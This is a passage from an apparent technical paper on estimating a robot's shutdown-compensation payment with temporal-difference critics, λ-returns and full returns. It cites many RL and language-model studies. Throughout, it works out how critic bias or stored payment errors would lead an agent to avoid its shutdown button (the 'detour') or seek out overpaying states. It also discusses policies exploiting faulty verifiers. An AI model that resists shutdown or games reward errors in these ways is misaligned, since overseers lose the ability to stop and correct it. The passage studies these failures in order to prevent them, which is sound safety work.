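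That mixture works so well because the error is the same along the whole route. If the error were instead 0.2 for every remaining step, still 2 at the start, each extra observed reward would remove 0.2 of bias. The best n-step return would be the five-step return, with a bias of 1, a variance of 20 and a mean squared error of 3.0 for ten targets. A λ-return with λ = 0.8 would have a bias of 1.1 and a variance of 11, which would lower the mean squared error to 2.3.

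### The general trade-off

The idea that longer returns trade bias for variance was an informal argument until Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, proved bounds on the error. In their setting, learning proceeds in phases. In each phase the agent gets $m$ new trajectories from every state and replaces each state's value with the average of its $k$-step returns. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is γ. If $\Delta_{t-1}$ is the largest error at any state before phase $t$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the largest error afterwards satisfies

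$$\Delta_t \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/\eta)}{m}} + \gamma^k \Delta_{t-1}.$$

The left-hand term bounds the noise from $k$ averaged rewards and grows with $k$. The other term is the old error multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so it shrinks as $k$ grows. The old error enters through the critic's estimate $k$ steps ahead. For λ-returns, the factor on the old error is $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ instead.

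The bound implies that, over many phases, long returns converge faster but level off at a higher error, so long returns work better early in training and shorter ones later. Kearns and Singh checked this on a ring of five states. Larger values of $k$ converged faster but to a worse final error, and a schedule that reduced $k$ during training beat every fixed value they tried.

The bound is less informative about the robot's payment. The robot doesn't discount its rewards, so γ = 1 and the bound equals the old error for every $k$. This matches the two-to-nine-step returns above, which keep their full bias until a return reaches the end of the episode. The bound also limits the size of an error regardless of its sign. To apply it to the gap, a designer would have to add the bounds for the two values, and that sum doesn't account for any cancellation between their errors.

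*Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* explains why λ = 0.8 beat the five-step return. It compares returns that look equally far ahead on average. Without discounting, a λ-return matches an n-step return when

$$\lambda = \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 0.5 for two steps, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. The paper proves that any weighted average of n-step returns has a lower variance than the single n-step return it matches, unless the TD errors are perfectly correlated. The proof assumes that all TD errors have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation.

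Returns from the same episode share their early TD errors, so averaging the returns can't reduce those errors. A later TD error appears only in the longer returns, so it has less weight in the average. If the errors are uncorrelated and the episode is long, the n-step return has $n$ times the variance of a single TD error, and the matching λ-return has $n^2/(2n-1)$ times that variance. For large $n$, averaging nearly halves the variance. The variance of the gap falls by the same factor, because the variances of two separate episodes add.

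Experiments in the same paper support the theorem even where its assumptions fail. On a random walk of 19 states, λ-returns gave a lower error than their matching n-step returns in all four pairs tested, though the errors were nearly identical at low learning rates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, learned significantly faster with λ-returns in seven of nine comparisons on simulated robots.

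### Errors in both branches

Traces can make the gap worse when the critic makes the same mistake about both branches. Let the parking states also be 2 too high. Parking lasts only two steps, so the full return has weight λ in the shutdown target, whose bias is $2(1-\lambda)$. The bias of the gap is

$$2(1-\lambda^9) - 2(1-\lambda) = 2(\lambda - \lambda^9).$$

| λ | Bias of continuation target | Bias of shutdown target | Bias of gap |
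|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.76 | 1.83 | 0.48 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each value becomes more accurate as λ rises, but the difference between them becomes less accurate until λ reaches about 0.76, because the short branch's error falls sooner. With ten targets from each branch, the mean squared error of the difference is 0.43 for one-step targets and 2.9 for λ = 0.9. When the error was only on the route, one-step targets did worst in the table.

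With fixed n-step returns, the bias in the estimated gap changes abruptly with n. The gap is unbiased with one-step targets, 2 too high with returns of two to nine steps, and unbiased again with ten-step returns.

A longer route makes this worse. For a route of 1,000 steps and λ = 0.95, the full return has almost no weight in the continuation target, and the gap is 1.9 too high. In the pause version, where the branches last ten and eleven steps, the absolute bias never exceeds 0.08. If the critic overestimated the route by 2 and underestimated parking by 2, one-step targets would make the gap 4 too high, and any increase in λ would help.

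Repeated learning changes the comparison again. The table below continues the earlier example of simultaneous sweeps with average rewards, in which every state's estimated value starts 2 too high.

| Sweeps completed | Compensation error, one-step | Compensation error, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.03 |
| 2 | +2 | +0.45 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.11 |
| 4 | +2 | +0.02 |
| 5–9 | +2 | less than +0.01 |
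| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Traces make the overpayment start earlier, but they also make it smaller and much shorter. The one-step target's advantage lasts for only one sweep. This is a good reason to use traces when an agent trains for a long time and its critic can represent the true values.

### Critics that cannot represent the true values

A critic with a separate value for each state eventually reaches the same correct values whatever λ is. A neural network may not be able to represent those values, and the choice of λ then changes the solution (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*). The bias in the gap between the shutdown and continuation values could therefore persist after training.

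For linear critics, which add up weighted features of the state, there is a bound on this lasting error. Bertsekas, Borkar and Nedić (2003), in *Improved Temporal Difference Methods with Linear Function Approximation*, report a result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that the final error is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}$$

times the smallest error the features allow. With a discount factor of 0.9, this factor is 10 for λ = 0, 2.8 for λ = 0.8 and 1 for λ = 1. A higher λ thus gives a better guarantee, but the guarantee weights each state by how often the agent visits it. In the robot's log, parking accounts for about 40 of 10,040 visits. The critic could be badly wrong about shutting down while its average error hardly changed.

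Recent work contradicts researchers' long-held belief that eligibility traces do not work with neural networks. Most deep systems have relied on stored experience and short returns. Ordinary TD learning can diverge with neural networks or with data from a different policy, and Elelimy and colleagues developed trace methods that address this weakness. Their method outperformed an earlier trace-based one in all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

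Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the way such methods combine traces with modern optimisers. Optimisers such as Adam give each weight its own learning rate and keep adjusting it. To match the λ-return, the learning rate must enter the trace at the moment the agent visits a state:

$$z \leftarrow \lambda z + \alpha_t \odot \nabla \hat V(s), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \delta\,z,$$

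where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. Multiplying the finished trace by the latest learning rate gives a different total update. Adam can't meet the requirement exactly, because it sets its rates from the sizes of the updates, and with λ-returns those depend on TD errors that have not happened yet. Elelimy and White built an optimiser that uses only the gradients of the value estimates to set the critic's rates. It matched or beat both Adam with the usual placement and plain gradient descent in every environment they tested. With it, trace methods also did about as well as PPO or better on most of the simulated robots, without storing past experience.

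This detail could affect a shutdown payment. Elelimy and White show that, with a linear critic and learning rates that differ between states, the two placements can converge to different values unless λ is 0. Adaptive optimisers often take larger steps on weights that rarely receive a gradient, such as those that matter only after a press. The wrong placement might therefore distort the shutdown value more than the continuation value. This is a conjecture, because the experiments measured agents' performance, not the accuracy of their critics.

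### A separate λ for each branch

The gap's bias rises and falls because one λ gives the full return a weight of $\lambda^9$ on the route and λ in parking. Choosing the best parameter for each value separately, $\lambda_N$ for continuation and $\lambda_S$ for shutdown, doesn't remove this bias. With ten pressed episodes, the best $\lambda_S$ would be about 0.99 because parking rewards vary so little, and this removes nearly all the parking error. With ten continuing episodes, the best $\lambda_N$ is 0.94. If both values start 2 too high, these choices leave the continuation value 0.85 too high and the resulting payment 0.84 too high.

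It is better to give the full return the same weight $w$ in both targets, which for this robot means setting $\lambda_S = \lambda_N^9$. If the critic's error is a constant $b_N$ along the route and a constant $b_S$ during parking, the bias of the gap becomes

$$(1-w)(b_N - b_S).$$

This is never larger in magnitude than the one-step bias, whether or not the errors match. With $\lambda_N = 0.9$, the matching $\lambda_S$ is about 0.39. The shutdown estimate then relies on the critic more than its own data would justify, so the designer accepts a worse $V_S$ to get a better estimate of the difference.

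Researchers who train language models have arrived at a similar rule. Their reward often comes only at the end of a response, and responses vary greatly in length. *VAPO* (2025) replaced a constant λ of 0.95 with one that depends on length. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, use the form

$$\lambda(L) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L},$$

where $L$ is the length of the response and α is here a constant chosen by the designer. For long responses this keeps the weight of the final outcome close to $e^{-1/\alpha}$. Applied to the robot with α = 1, it gives λ = 0.9 on the route and 0.5 in parking, and reduces the gap's bias from 1.03 to 0.23. It needs care with short branches, because the value of 0.4 that Qi and colleagues preferred would make λ negative for a two-step parking routine.

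They tested the rule by training a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems. With λ fixed at 0.99, the model learned the problems fastest, but its score on a separate competition test declined after an early peak. With λ = 1, the model avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The length-dependent λ gave the best compromise. The comparison is about choosing actions, so it supports the reasoning behind the rule but does not show that the rule would improve a payment.

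Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) published the nearest precedent for learning a difference with its own λ, in *Separating value functions across time-scales*. They learn the differences between one state's values under successively larger discount factors. Each difference can have its own learning rate and λ. For linear critics, they prove that learning the differences gives the same result as learning the value directly if the learning rates are equal, the products of λ and the discount factor are equal, and the starting estimates add up to the ordinary critic's starting estimate. Any benefit must therefore come from using different settings, and they report gains on Atari games with frequent rewards. Their method relies on both values describing the same trajectory, so that the next reward cancels. The robot's branches have different states and rewards, so their difference would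 need a different recursion.

### How payment errors reach the actor

An actor can also learn from λ-returns, and its λ determines how much a payment error affects its choices. Each TD error affects the choice made $\ell$ steps earlier with weight $\lambda^{\ell}$, as *TPPO* (2026) explains for language models.

Recall the robot whose critic puts $V_N$ at 9 instead of 10 and $V_S$ at 0 instead of −1, so that its compensation is 2 too low. If each error is constant along its branch, the mistake appears after a press as a TD error of −1 on the second parking step. Without a press it appears as +1 on the tenth route step. Traced back to the robot's earlier choice, these become $-\lambda^2$ and $+\lambda^{10}$, so a press looks worse than no press by

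$$\lambda^2 + \lambda^{10}.$$

This is 0 for λ = 0, about 1.16 for λ = 0.9, 1.50 for λ = 0.95 and the full 2 for λ = 1. The detour gives up 0.3 of reward to reduce the chance of a press by a quarter. At λ = 0.9, the detour appears to save 0.29, so the robot goes straight. At λ = 0.95, a common default for PPO, it appears to save 0.38, and the robot learns to avoid its button.

The actor and the critic don't have to use the same λ. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) suggests 0.95 for the actor and 1 for the critic. Qi and colleagues also train their critic with λ = 1, as do Wei and colleagues. Qi and colleagues found that a critic trained with λ = 0.99 soon matched its targets almost perfectly while policy training remained unstable. Those targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic could match them easily even when they were wrong. Comparing the critic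 with observed returns is therefore a better test of whether a payment is accurate than comparing it with its own targets.

For an agent with a shutdown payment, a high λ for the critic and a λ near 0 for the actor look attractive. The high λ is meant to make the payment accurate, and the low λ to keep the remaining error from influencing the actor's choices. No published experiment appears to have tried this combination on such an agent. The low λ would also make the actor depend heavily on the critic for everything else it learns.

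Wei and colleagues measured how that dependence affects performance in more than 1,200 training runs. They compared PPO with a critic-free method that compares the total rewards of several episodes from the same starting point. PPO generally did better when each update used few episodes. On a 25-step pendulum task, the critic-free method overtook PPO at 256 episodes per update when PPO's actor relied heavily on its critic, and at about 1,000 when the actor relied on the critic less. On a harder 200-step task with a simulated running robot, PPO with lighter reliance on the critic was still ahead at 65,536 episodes per update. An actor with a λ near 0 would be at the greatest disadvantage when data is plentiful, because larger batches don't remove the critic's bias.

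## Full returns and when they are worth their variance

With λ = 1, each state's target is the full return, which contains none of the critic's estimates. Over many episodes, these returns average to the state's true value under the policy that produced the episodes, however wrong the critic was at first.

For the robot, the simplest version needs no network. The designer averages the returns of the 1,000 continuing episodes, averages those of the 20 pressed ones and subtracts. The two averages come from separate episodes, so their sampling errors are independent and their variances add:

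$$\text{Var}(\text{estimated gap}) = \frac{\sigma_N^2}{m_N} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{m_S},$$

where σ² is the variance of one return on a branch and $m$ is the number of episodes.

Under permanent shutdown, the variance of the estimated gap is 40/1,000 + 0.5/20, so the standard error is about 0.25 for a gap of 11. In the pause version, the variance is 40/1,000 + 36.5/20, so the standard error is about 1.4 for a gap of 2. Twenty pressed episodes are therefore more than enough for permanent shutdown but far too few for a pause.

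The detour from the earlier examples becomes worthwhile once the compensation is more than 1.2 too low. Under permanent shutdown, an error that large would be almost five standard errors. In the pause version, roughly one log in five would make the compensation at least 1.2 too low, and another one in five would make it at least 1.2 too high. The designer would need nearly 1,500 pressed episodes to make the pause estimate as accurate as the shutdown estimate.

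These figures are for one state, the start of the ten-step route. If people stop the robot in many different places, the twenty pressed episodes have to cover all of them, or a network has to generalise from one place to another.

### Errors that the training loss hides

A payment can be wrong even when TD errors are small, and full returns can reveal the mistake. Suppose the critic is right about parking but overrates the route by 0.2 for every remaining step, so it overrates the start by 2. Its mean squared TD error is 4.04, compared with 4.00 for a perfect critic, a difference nobody would notice on a training curve. Over 1,000 episodes, the full returns average 2.0 less than the critic's estimate, with a standard error of 0.2.

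The combination-lock experiments show this happening in trained networks. Park and colleagues found that one-step and 64-step critics had similar TD errors, but the one-step critic's values were much further from the truth, and their error grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. In a modified version of the task, Xu and colleagues found that the one-step critic's error was roughly a thousand times larger on a lock of 4,096 states than on one of 512. The 64-step critic avoided this increase. Both studies could calculate the true values exactly, so they measured accuracy directly, but only for single values.

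A designer can use full returns to test the payment even if another estimator sets it. For each episode, the designer subtracts the critic's estimate from the observed return, using the continuation value if the episode continued and the shutdown value if the button was pressed. The average difference on the pressed branch, minus the average on the continuing branch, estimates the compensation error. For the robot whose critic puts the two values at 9 and 0, continuing returns average 1 higher than predicted and pressed returns 1 lower, so the estimated error is about −2. Under permanent shutdown, this is nearly eight standard errors from zero. In the pause version, an error of 2 would be only 1.5 standard errors, and the test would often miss it. The test also needs episodes that the critic did not train on, since a large network can memorise the returns it has seen.

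### Fresh noise and stored error

An average squared error treats all mistakes alike, but an agent's incentives don't. Suppose that after a press in state $s$ the payment is wrong by $e(s) + \eta$. The stored error $e(s)$ sits in the critic's weights and is the same every time the robot reaches that state. The fresh noise $\eta$ is a new random draw at each press and averages zero whatever the robot does. If a press has probability $p$, the robot's expected return is

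$$V_N + p\,\big(e(s) + \mathbb{E}[\eta]\big) = V_N + p\,e(s).$$

The noise has no effect on this average, however large it is.

A designer with an accurate simulator could ensure that all of the error is drawn anew at each press. The simulator would run two episodes from the robot's current state, one with the press and one without, and the designer would give the robot the difference between the two returns as compensation. Under permanent shutdown, this compensation would have a standard deviation of 6.4, so it would sometimes be close to 0 and sometimes above 20. The robot would still average 10 with or without a press, and the detour would lose it 0.3. A critic that always sets the compensation at 9 has a squared error of only 4, compared with about 40 for the simulator, but it makes the detour worth taking.

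Stored errors can do damage even if they average zero across states, because a policy can favor states with positive errors. Suppose the robot can wait in either of two loading bays. The gap is 11 in both, but the compensation computed from the critic would be 13 in one and 9 in the other. With an even chance of a press, the robot gains 1 on average by waiting in the first bay, and it gains more if it can make a press there more likely. With ten bays and independent stored errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest excess compensation would be about 1.5 on average.

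A critic trained on full returns still stores the sampling error from its twenty pressed episodes, so it repeats the same error each time it is used. Using the return of a randomly chosen logged episode instead doesn't help, because those returns average to the same wrong number. Getting independent noise each time requires running new episodes, and a flaw in the simulator that generates them would again introduce a fixed error.

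Noise can also create an incentive in other ways. If the robot could see the draw in advance and block a press without losing reward, it would allow only the presses that overpay, and gain about 2.5 on average each time a press was due. A rule that sets negative payments to zero would also raise the average payment. In the pause version, where payments should average 2 with a standard deviation of 8.7, the average would rise to about 4.6 if the payments are normally distributed. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses a related problem in language-model training. When the true reward is 0 or 1 and noise sometimes flips it, the noise can only lower the reward for a correct answer and raise it for a wrong one. The errors therefore don't average zero, and the model converges to a worse policy.

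Learning algorithms that take the maximum over noisy estimates have a similar problem, since the maximum tends to pick whichever estimate is too high. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) confirms in experiments that this overestimation grows with the noise and is worse when the actions have similar values. This applies to an agent that is indifferent to its button, because the payment makes the values of a press and no press equal. A method that gradually replaced the maximum with an average still overestimated early in training but eventually reached the right values.

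### Evidence from faulty rewards

No experiment has compared fresh and stored errors in a shutdown payment. The nearest evidence comes from language models whose reward depends on a verifier, a program or another model that marks answers right or wrong. Earlier work had looked at random noise, but *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied verifiers that consistently misjudge any answer with a certain property. Depending on the kind of mistake, training slowed, stalled or collapsed. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that random errors mostly delay learning. It also concludes that training plateaus or collapses when the verifier rewards wrong answers that the model can learn to produce, while consistent errors that the model cannot trigger do limited or gradual damage. The review adds that random errors can also lower the final score when the training budget is fixed and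 a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

This supports the argument about the loading bays, with one qualification. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that under policy-gradient training, errors on outputs that the initial policy rarely produces have a negligible effect on the outcome. The robot might therefore take a long time to exploit a reward that is far too high in a bay it almost never visits. However, the designer can't rely on this without knowing which bays the robot will visit after further training.

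### What the noise costs in learning speed

Reward noise that doesn't change the best policy still makes that policy harder to find. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that adding independent, zero-mean noise to each reward leaves the gradient of a basic policy-gradient method unbiased but increases its variance.

For the robot, the increase is moderate. Suppose it has learned that the detour loses 0.3 once the average returns differ by two standard errors. With exact payments, this takes about 2,200 episodes of each kind. It takes about 3,600 if each payment is estimated from a single pair of simulated episodes, and about 2,400 if each is estimated from ten pairs. In the pause version, using a single pair raises the requirement from about 3,400 to 6,000. *On Training in Imagination* examines the same kind of tradeoff for a fixed reward-labelling budget, which can cover a few accurate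 labels or many noisy ones. Here the tradeoff is between more simulated pairs per press and more training episodes.

An unbiased payment with fresh noise slows the robot's learning, but the robot still reaches the right choice. With a stored error of −2, more training makes the robot avoid its button more reliably. The noisy payment is therefore safer for an actor that learns from observed returns, provided the designer can run the extra episodes. An actor that chooses by one-step values from the same critic doesn't need the noisy payment, because the stored error cancels out of its choices.

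### How many returns are enough

If the designer has to store an estimate, its error will persist whether it comes from bias or from sampling, and squared error becomes a reasonable way to compare methods. Let $v_F$ be the variance of one full-return target for the gap, $v_1$ the variance of one one-step target, and $b$ the bias of the one-step target for the gap. With $m$ returns and a fixed critic, the mean squared errors are

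$$\frac{v_F}{m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{v_1}{m} + b^2.$$

Full returns are more accurate when the first is smaller, which means

$$m > \frac{v_F - v_1}{b^2}.$$

In the earlier example, the critic overrates only the permanent-shutdown robot's route, by 2. The two variances are 40 and 4, so the break-even point is (40 − 4)/2² = 9 returns. Including the noise from parking barely changes it.

| Bias of the gap | Break-even number of returns |
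|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 144 |
| 0.2 | 900 |
| 0 | never |

The bias in this rule must be the bias in the gap between the continuation and shutdown values. If the critic overrates both branches by 3, the errors cancel and the payment is already right on average. A designer who looked only at the continuation value would still switch to full returns after four episodes, which would only add noise. If the critic overrates continuing by 2 and underrates shutting down by 2, the bias in the gap is 4, and three full returns are enough to justify switching.

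The robot's log has different numbers of episodes on each branch, so the comparison needs a separate term for each. Full returns are better when

$$\frac{40-4}{1{,}000} + \frac{\sigma_S^2 - 0.25}{20} < b^2,$$

where 0.25 is the variance of one parking reward. Under permanent shutdown this holds if the gap's bias is larger than about 0.22. In the pause version it has to be larger than about 1.36. A bias that large is also less likely there, since a paused robot returns to the familiar route.

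Applying the rule requires $b$, which nobody knows in advance. The designer can estimate it by comparing full returns with one-step targets on the same episodes. For the route, the standard error of that comparison is $\sqrt{36/m}$, which is also the bias at which the two methods break even. A bias just large enough to justify full returns is therefore only one standard error in size, and the data can't reliably distinguish it from zero. Near the break-even point, the choice matters little for accuracy, and a designer who worries about large hidden errors has some reason to prefer full returns.

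Longer branches increase both the extra variance of full returns and the critic's squared bias. Suppose the value of parking is exact and the critic overrates the route by 0.2 per remaining step. Full returns are then the better choice from the twelfth episode on a ten-step route, but from the second on a hundred-step route, because the extra variance grows in proportion to length while the squared bias grows with the square of length. If the errors at different steps were independent, the squared bias would typically grow only in proportion to length, and the break-even number of episodes would hardly change.

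The rule assumes that the critic stays fixed, so it is most useful for a network whose error persists after long training.

Wei and colleagues measured a similar break-even point for policy gradients. Their error is also a squared bias that larger batches can't reduce, plus a variance that shrinks in proportion to the batch size $B$. Because modern optimisers largely ignore the length of a gradient, they mainly studied its direction. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between an estimated gradient and the true one as

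$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the similarity that an infinitely large batch would reach and ν measures the noise. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two gradients point the same way. To test the formula, they used about two million episodes to estimate a reference gradient. On the simulated running robot, the median error of the predicted similarity was 0.003.

On the 25-step pendulum task, the critic-free method had overtaken PPO with heavy bootstrapping at 256 episodes per update. It did so at 4 episodes per update when episodes were 5 steps long, and only at 65,536 when they were 200 steps long. Longer episodes thus made the critic more useful, the reverse of the hundred-step example above. One likely reason is that all the critics in these experiments learned from full returns, so small bootstrapping errors could not build up along the episode. On a scale from 0 to 1,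 PPO with no bootstrapping in its actor scored within 0.004 of PPO with light bootstrapping. These results cover gradients and task scores, but not the accuracy of a value gap.

### Experiments with games and simulated control

Measuring small value differences with full returns can require many samples, as early work on backgammon showed. Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, describe experiments from the 1990s in which a program chose each move by playing many simulated games to the end from every candidate position. A typical position has about 20 legal moves, whose values often differ by around 0.01 points. They estimated that separating such moves takes 10,000 or more games per move. Every game is worth at least one point to one side, so for an evenly matched position, even 10,000 games per move leave a standard error of about 0.014 in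 the difference between two moves. The program saved time by dropping moves that were clearly worse than the best or practically as good.

Choosing moves by simulating games made weak players much stronger. One simple network lost an average of 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong program trained with eligibility traces, but only 0.01 when it used simulated games to choose its moves. Its average loss per move on 800 test positions fell from 0.040 to 0.012 points. With larger networks, full games took too long, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped each one after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. This reduced one larger network's average loss from 0.0152 to 0.0032 points per move. The shortened games were at least ten times faster, partly because fewer dice rolls meant less variance. The full and shortened games used different networks, so the results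 don't show which is more accurate for the same player. But they measure the quality of decisions that depend on value differences, so they are more relevant to a shutdown payment than most game scores are.

Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) made the first careful comparison in deep reinforcement learning, in *TD or not TD*. In three tasks set in a first-person 3D game, they varied the number of observed rewards in each target. Q-learning scored best with 20 rewards per target and worse with one-step targets or full returns. They then tested a method that never bootstraps but counts only the next 32 steps. It matched or beat the bootstrapping methods on most of the 3D tasks. With a noisier reward, it lost less than 1% of its score, while the bootstrapping methods lost significantly more. It did worse overall on Atari games.

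When the only reward came at the end of the episode, this method scored 43.3, compared with 75.9 for 20-step Q-learning. A cut-off horizon would be a poor choice for the robot too. If the designer counted only the next five steps, the continuation value would be 5 and the shutdown value would still be −1. The payment would then be 6 instead of the correct 11, because the cut-off leaves out half of the route but still counts all of the parking.

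Amiranashvili and colleagues also found that scores fell when the horizon was longer than 32 steps. They suggest that the variance of long sums obscures the fine differences between actions' values, as in backgammon, but they didn't measure those differences. To test what the networks had learned about the images, they froze the lower layers of a trained network and retrained the rest on a combat task. Networks whose lower layers had learned without bootstrapping scored 32 to 35, and those whose lower layers had learned from 20-step targets scored 18 to 20. A shared critic relies on such layers for both branches, so full returns might also help a payment indirectly, by improving those layers.

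Full returns also depend on the policy that produced the episodes, because they measure that policy's value, and stored data often comes from an older or worse one. Xu and colleagues tested this by inserting wrong actions into the combination-lock data, so that between 12% and 75% of the 64-step sequences contained at least one. The 64-step critic's error rose sharply at every level of corruption, while the one-step critic was unaffected. On seven of eight long simulated robot tasks, 200-step targets did worse than 100-step targets. Their method extends a target past a stored action only if the critic assigns that action a value at least as high as that of the best of several alternatives. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step ones. If the robot's log came from an older policy that earned 0.9 per step, full returns would put the continuation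 value at 9, and averaging more episodes would not correct it.

One recent robotics result favours bootstrapping. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trained a model to predict, at each moment of an attempt, whether a robot would succeed. Bootstrapped targets produced predictions that were much more consistent over time than full-return targets did. The paper's explanation is that an ideal bootstrapped target has the same average as the final outcome but less variance. Such a target has zero bias, so under the break-even rule full returns could never be the better choice. The explanation is weaker for a real critic because its bootstrapped targets contain its own errors.

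### Experiments with language models

Recent work on language models mostly trains critics on full returns, and the structure of the reward helps explain why. The robot's return is the sum of ten random rewards, so its variance grows with the length of the route. A model solving a mathematics problem usually gets a single reward at the end. If that reward is 0 or 1, the variance of the full return is at most 0.25, however long the answer is. Full returns would be worth using to avoid a bias of 0.1 after at most 25 samples.

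*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* makes a similar argument and describes a policy that exploited an error stored in the critic. The researchers started the critic, as is common, from a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. This critic gave low values to unfinished text, especially near the beginning, so early words appeared to improve the answer more than they did. The language model learned to write shorter answers, and its performance collapsed. The researchers fixed this by training the critic on full returns from a frozen policy before the main training began.

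On problems from a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 5.6% with ordinary PPO and 41.9% with both this pretraining and a separate λ = 1 for the critic. Without the separate λ, it scored 29.4%. That drop could come from the actor's λ rather than the critic's, because on two of the three tests the scores are identical to those of a run in which both the actor and the critic used λ = 1. *VAPO* adopted both the pretraining and the separate λ.

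Qi and colleagues ran a cleaner test, keeping the actor's λ at 0.99 and changing only the critic's target, from a bootstrapped one with λ = 0.99 to the observed final reward. Training became faster and more stable, and scores on a separate competition test were steadier. This is good evidence that bootstrapping had been harming the critic, but it is indirect because it comes from the policy's rewards and scores.

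*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring a value gap. A language model can restart from any point in a partly written answer, because the text so far is the complete state. This lets the method replace the critic by generating nine new continuations at each reasoning step and using their average reward as the value. To check accuracy, the study generated 256 continuations from each step and treated their average reward as the true value.

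The ordinary critic's estimates were within 0.05 of this reference for at most 65% of steps, and the fresh averages were that close for 70% to 90%. An average of nine samples can't be that close when the chance of success is one half, because the nearest possible values, 4/9 and 5/9, both miss by more than 0.05. The fresh averages' high percentages must come from the many steps at which success or failure was almost settled.

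They also sampled five possible next steps from a common starting point and tested whether each method could identify the one with the highest true value. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance (20%), while the fresh averages were highly accurate throughout. Yet the critic looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in its targets. A critic can do that by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell apart two steps in the same solution. A robot's critic could likewise predict most returns well and still be wrong about the effect of a press, especially when only 20 of 1,020 episodes contain one.

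The improvement came from averaging new returns at the state being evaluated, which a simulator could also do for the robot at the moment of a press. It doesn't show that full returns are better training targets than bootstrapped ones. As Kazemnejad and colleagues describe it, their critic was also trained to predict observed returns, but it failed to generalise, and its errors grew towards the end of solutions, where the text was less like its training data. Training on full returns therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will get differences right.

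The experiment also compared training with one, three and nine fresh continuations per step. Even one gives an unbiased, though noisy, policy gradient, and training worked with all three numbers. More continuations gave better accuracy and, despite slower iterations, faster progress overall. With nine, each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. The method still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one third for the smaller.

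## Whether the two branches reach the same later states

Training on full returns uses an episode to value a state only if the episode passed through that state. One-step learning can use other episodes too. Suppose a critic stores one value per state, and the designers train it repeatedly on the whole log until its estimates stop changing. Each estimate then equals the average reward the robot received in that state plus the average estimate for the states that came next.

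In the pause version, both continuing and pressed episodes pass through the state with nine route steps left, so all 1,020 episodes contribute to its estimate. The estimate for parking is the estimate for that state plus two parking rewards, averaged over the 20 pressed episodes.

The break-even rule for full returns compared their variance with the bias of a fixed critic. A critic that stores one value per state and has converged on its data has no such lasting bias, so only variance needs to be compared.

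### How much pooling helps a single value

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how much a settled TD critic gains over averages of full returns. They consider tasks with finitely many states and let the number of recorded trajectories grow. Their Theorem 7.2 says that TD's mean squared error, divided by that of full returns, approaches a number they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. If no trajectory visits a state twice, the coefficient for a state $s$ is

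$$C(s) = \sum_x w(x)\,P(\text{visited } s \mid \text{visited } x).$$

The sum runs over $s$ itself and every state that can follow it. The weight $w(x)$ is the share of the variance in returns from $s$ that arises at $x$, and the weights add up to 1. The probability is the fraction of trajectories through $x$ that passed through $s$ first. If every trajectory that reaches the later states passed through $s$, the coefficient is 1 and TD has no advantage. If most of them did not, the coefficient is small and TD uses much more data than full returns do.

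For the start of parking in the pause version, the return has a variance of 36.5, of which 0.5 comes from parking and 36 from the route. Every visit to the parking states came through the start of parking, but only 20 of the 1,020 visits to each later route state did. The coefficient is therefore

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 + 36 \times \tfrac{20}{1{,}020}}{36.5} \approx 0.033.$$

TD estimates the shutdown value with about one-thirtieth the mean squared error of full returns, reducing the standard error from 1.35 to 0.25. It barely improves the estimate of the continuation value (coefficient 0.98), because the pressed episodes add only 2% to the data on the route.

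*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) shows that least-squares TD, which solves for the settled estimates directly, can reach a given relative accuracy far more efficiently than full returns. The result concerns very small quantities related to events that take a long time to occur. A press is rare in the robot's log, but the payment isn't a tiny number, so the result is only an analogy.

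### Differences and the crossing time

TD's advantage over averaging full returns can be even larger when estimating the difference between two values. With full returns, the variance of the estimated difference is the sum of the two averages' variances, and each grows with the number of steps to the end. Cheikhi and Russo's Theorem 8.4 bounds TD's error in terms of the crossing time, which is the expected time until trajectories from the two starting states have visited a state in common, when the trajectories are paired to make that time as short as possible.

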